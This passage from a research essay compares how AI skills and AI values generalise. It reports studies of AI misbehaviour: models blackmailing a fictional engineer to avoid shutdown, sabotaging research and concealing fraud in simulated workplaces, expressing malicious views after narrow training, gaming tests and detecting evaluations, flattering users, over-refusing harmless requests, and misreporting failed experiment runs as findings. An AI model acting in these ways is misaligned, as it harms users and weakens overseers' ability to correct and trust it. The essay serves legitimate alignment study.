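where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on d². Developers should therefore let the system move further only as the logarithm of the data grows. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable improvement by only about 41%. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, but the formula also fitted the experiments closely.

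These results suggest that a learned reward is safe to use in moderation, and that collecting more data raises the limit on safe use only slowly. They don't show where that limit lies for real human judgements, because the experiments used a model in place of people.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The CoinRun agent learned something narrower than its trainers intended, but language models can also learn something much broader. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

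Training the model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in situations unrelated to coding. It seems to have treated the examples as evidence of what sort of assistant it was. A control experiment supports this reading. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, training on the same code did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The model apparently carried over the bad intention that the code implied in the original examples.

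*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) lists other studies in which training a model to flatter users, or to exploit flaws in its training tasks, led to wider misbehaviour. Training for good traits can also have side effects. Models trained to be warmer made more factual errors and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

This is strong evidence that values generalise and that training teaches more than a collection of separate habits. But developers have little control over how values generalise, because choosing the training examples doesn't determine what the model learns from them. People often discover what it learned only by testing the finished model.

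If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source, good behaviour might too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer*, even training without health or science data improved results on health benchmarks. Hostile prompts and later harmful training also did less damage to these models.

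### Teaching values so that they carry over

Much of the work in 2026 tries to find out which kinds of training make good values carry over reliably to new situations. One idea is to change what a model expects AI systems to be like. Language models' training data includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AIs that turn on people, and the models may learn to behave like those AIs.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining as a remedy on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between the first phase of training and the later phases that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the good action when they could have misbehaved, a second on as many documents about AIs that chose the bad one, and a third on neither set. All three then received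 the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs usually did no better than the copy that had read about bad ones, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. Perhaps the documents mainly drew the model's attention to misbehaviour, whether they described good AIs or bad ones.

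Anthropic had better results with different training material. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. They tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

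| Examples used in further training | Tokens | Rate of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but it also reasons about its ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| An assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising because those examples look much less like the test than the others do. In them, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the document that sets out its intended character, the rate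 of bad actions rose back to 19%.

In another experiment, models were trained on documents about that same text, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and on stories about admirable AIs. Their rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In related tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. This suggests that the training made the test a less reliable measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. Models exposed to the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

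In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later searched for new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. They found leading models from several companies secretly altering code, helping to conceal fraud and mislabelling data. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use, but they do show that solving the blackmail scenario did not remove the wider problem.

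The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments differed in too many ways to establish that reasons carry over to new situations while stories don't. Anthropic followed its documents with some safety training, but OpenAI did not. The documents, models and tests also differed. The comparisons within *Teaching Claude Why* are more convincing because the researchers changed the examples and kept the model and the test the same.

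A related approach, model spec midtraining, uses documents that describe a model following its specification. Liu and colleagues say the aim is for later training on one principle to spread to the whole specification.

Liu and colleagues asked whether this spreading is predictable. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and trained separate copies of four models, each on one value. They measured how training changed each copy's behaviour on all 66 values, using 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. Their score is the share of the gap between a model's original rate of following a value and 100% that training closes. If a model followed a value 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the score is 0.5.

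Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the two values by the model's internal activity when it did and didn't follow each one gave a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible for a method of this kind was about 0.89. In a further test with 64 sets of six values, models trained on sets with more similar internal patterns kept to their values better after the researchers inserted text as if the models had said it.

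A correlation of 0.45 is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The result for the descriptions is more worrying, because developers write their specifications in words and decide which values belong together largely through discussion.

### Comparing skills with values

Testing the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment requires experiments that measure both, and there are few. In the clearest, CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over better than its goal. But the design of the training levels made this likely. The obstacles varied from level to level, so the agent learned to handle obstacles in general, while the coin stayed in the same place. If the designers had moved the coin and kept the obstacles the same, the agent would probably have still tried to get the coin but failed to get past new obstacles.

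CoinRun shows that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation when its goal does not, but it provides little evidence about which of them is naturally more fragile. A fair comparison would give both the same variety in training and then change both by the same amount, but it isn't clear what would count as the same amount.

CoinRun illustrates why a wrong goal can do more harm in a capable system. An agent that loses only its goal still moves efficiently, but to the wrong place, whereas an agent that loses its skill falls into a pit.

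OpenAI's experiment measured both abilities and behaviour in three copies of a language model. The copies did equally well on hard science questions and programming contests, so reading about good or bad AIs had changed their answers to questions about AI behaviour without affecting their abilities. Later training in mathematics and programming also improved behaviour on all the conversational tests except blackmail. This doesn't fit the simple view that competence grows while values fail to keep up, though the evidence comes from a single model and tests that people wrote.

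### What behaviour leaves open

Behaviour can show that a system lacks a particular goal more easily than it can show which goal the system has. An agent that runs past a coin in plain view isn't reliably pursuing coins. It might instead be trying to go right, or to reach the tall wall that stood beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell these apart, and the results supported going right. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single answer to what the agent "wanted".

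Language models are also harder to test because they may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI warns that exposing a model to text about misbehaving AIs could make it better at detecting evaluations, which would improve its scores without improving its values. The cause of bad behaviour can also be unclear. Lynch and colleagues note that a model that helps a fraudster may have failed to detect the fraud, or may have detected it and helped anyway, and these failures call for different remedies. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish them, but it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

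Looking inside the network may eventually help, and the internal patterns that Liu and colleagues measured already help somewhat. But Liu and colleagues judged those patterns by how well they predicted behaviour in further tests, and a system like the imaginary one that loves pi could behave well in all of those tests.

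## Where AI systems have improved fastest and what feedback they had

The record of AI systems in use is less tidy than a controlled experiment but much larger, and it suggests another explanation for the asymmetry. Systems may improve fastest where answers are easy to check, and it may matter less whether those answers concern facts or values. Answers to many factual questions are easy to check, while answers to few questions of value are, so the two explanations often predict the same thing. Their predictions differ for facts that are hard to check and values that are easy to measure.

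| | Cheap, prompt check | No ready check |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fact | Storm tracks, news events, programming | Which research proposal is more promising, which finding matters |
| Mostly value | How often a model flatters or deceives on a fixed test | Whether a model is helpful and safe in ordinary conversation |

If progress depends on whether a task is factual, AI systems should be getting better at both forecasting storms and judging research proposals. If it depends on whether the answers can be checked, they should be getting better at forecasting storms and at avoiding flattery on a fixed test, but improving more slowly at judging proposals.

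### Storms and news events

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within days. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reported that, up to early September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, but had predicted storms' strength only about as well. Forecasters learn a storm's strength about as soon as its position, so equally quick feedback does not guarantee equal gains.

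Forecasting tournaments cover messier questions, and their record goes back further. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
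| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best people are still ahead.

Events were settling questions throughout this period, yet the bots did worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024 and then almost caught up. This pattern is more likely to have come from improvements in the general-purpose models behind the bots than from steady correction of their errors against outcomes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits more computation and notes that the same models can now solve important open problems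 in mathematics. If he is right, much of the bots' skill came from training on other things, and the tournaments mostly measured it. Training directly on outcomes can also help, as it did for Turtel and colleagues' model, but the tournament scores can't separate the two causes.

### Work that a program can mark

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. It calls this the model's time horizon. Most of the tasks involve software. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

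The rate of growth is better established than the number of hours. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

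Even automatic checks can be wrong, because people write the scoring programs and can make mistakes much as raters can. When METR revised a task, it was usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily earn full marks without doing the work.

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that no program can mark, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff judged the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. But the staff placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". So models do improve at work that nobody can check easily. It is hard to say whether they improve more slowly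 than at checkable work, because a step like that can't be converted into a number of hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR (2026) also limited its comparison of two Anthropic models to checkable work. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", and thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

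In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that tests of this kind greatly overstate how well models do real work. He compares estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates were converted from a general index, not measured directly, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible, but a 33-fold gap would still be large after sizeable corrections for these problems.

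It's less clear that checking explains the gap. Much of the work inside these companies is programming, which engineers can test, but real assignments also come with vague instructions and missing context. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes its agents' performance as uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Engineers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it is, so being easy to check evidently doesn't make a task easy to do.

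### Questions that take judgement

Choosing the better of two research proposals is partly a question of fact, because researchers could carry out both and see which one worked. But that would take months, and they would still have to agree on which result was worth having.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored lower.

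The later fall from 60% could be chance, so it doesn't show that models are getting worse at this. With 92 pairs, a score from guessing typically differs from 50% by about five points, and the original 60% was only about twice that far above 50%. The labels are also opinions, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Still, scores near 50% would be very surprising if newer models had caught up with people.

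Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

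GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Although these failures were visible in the results, it reported them as a key finding about what the models could do. According to the argument that competent systems repair their own factual errors, the failed runs should have led it to look for its mistake, as the absurd bridge simulation would.

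In a second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model had improved a great deal at work that only a person could grade, while OpenAI's had not improved. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index does not reflect the large difference between them on this work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is some evidence against the view that judging is easier than doing.

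Progress on hard factual questions therefore seems to have occurred in one area but not in another. The evidence is thin, and its cases mix facts with values, since whether a chart is clear or a finding is important depends partly on what readers care about.

### Values with a measure and without one

Flattery and deception are failures of value that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten such failures in small open models. The agents reduced the failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

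This result, compared with *TASTE* from the same month, favours the rival explanation. Both concern research on AI safety. AI systems outdid experienced people when they had a score to improve, but struggled to recognise the better proposal when they had none. The tasks differ in other ways, though. An agent with a score can try dozens of ideas and keep whatever works, while a judge of proposals sees each one only once.

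This is also nearly all the evidence on measurable values, apart from experiments such as Anthropic's on blackmail. It comes from small models and from failures that someone had already defined. A test for flattery counts only the kinds its designers thought of, and optimising hard against any such score can make it misleading, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

Some of the original asymmetry remains, and much of the difficulty has shifted to writing the test. People have to decide where politeness ends and flattery begins before they can count cases of flattery, but they can record a storm's track without making that kind of decision.

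Nobody has written an automatic check for most of what developers want from a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection based one stage of training on "verifiable, correctness-anchored data". It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Beam's abilities kept improving as Reflection added computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

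Reflection also used reinforcement learning to train for safety, but its main safety result is a pair of rates. On average, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Each rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. If ten in every 1,000 requests were harmful, Beam would answer about one harmful request and fail to help with 183 harmless ones. A hypothetical, more relaxed model that turned away 80% of harmful requests and helped with 90% of harmless ones would answer two and fail to help with 99. Beam's caution would therefore lead to about 95 more needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are, and measuring the rates more precisely won't settle that.

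Feedback that is easy to collect can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update.

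The ratings were plentiful, quick and almost free, and they accurately recorded what users approved of at that moment. A public outcry led to the mistake being corrected, so people can give prompt feedback on values when the fault is obvious to them, but subtler flattery might have pleased everyone and gone uncorrected.

### Money, data, effort and measurement

Companies' uneven efforts could explain much of the pattern. Epoch AI found that progress recently sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Laboratories had targeted both subjects, and both are easy to check automatically. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can build small machine-learning systems. Its tasks are also scored automatically, but models attempt them without external tools, a set-up that has received little attention in recent reinforcement learning.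 Where companies direct their effort may therefore matter more than whether results are easy to check, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

The effects of effort and checking on progress are hard to separate, because laboratories use their computing power where training works, and training works best where a program can mark the answers. Programming also attracts effort because customers pay for it. To separate the two effects, we would want a skill that companies had spent heavily on without having a good way to check it. Helpfulness in conversation comes close, but there is no agreed scale for comparing its progress with that of programming.

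The amount of data differs just as much. Weather agencies have tracked hurricanes for many decades, whereas *TASTE* has 92 pairs of proposals. A model trained on a hundred thousand proposals and their outcomes might judge new ones well. Collecting those records would be slow and expensive, partly because nobody observes what a rejected proposal would have achieved.

The choice of tasks can bias measurements of AI progress in either direction. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because those are the ones a program can score, and this makes AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work. Epoch's trial has the opposite bias because it tests what AI can't yet do. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

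Researchers could compare the two kinds of feedback more cleanly by training two copies of a model on the same forecasting questions, one on what happened and the other on experts' opinions of its forecasts, and then scoring both on outcomes not used in training. Because the subject, budget and data would be the same, any difference in scores would come from the feedback. The scoring step would be a problem for values, because researchers would have to score the copies against more opinions instead of outcomes.
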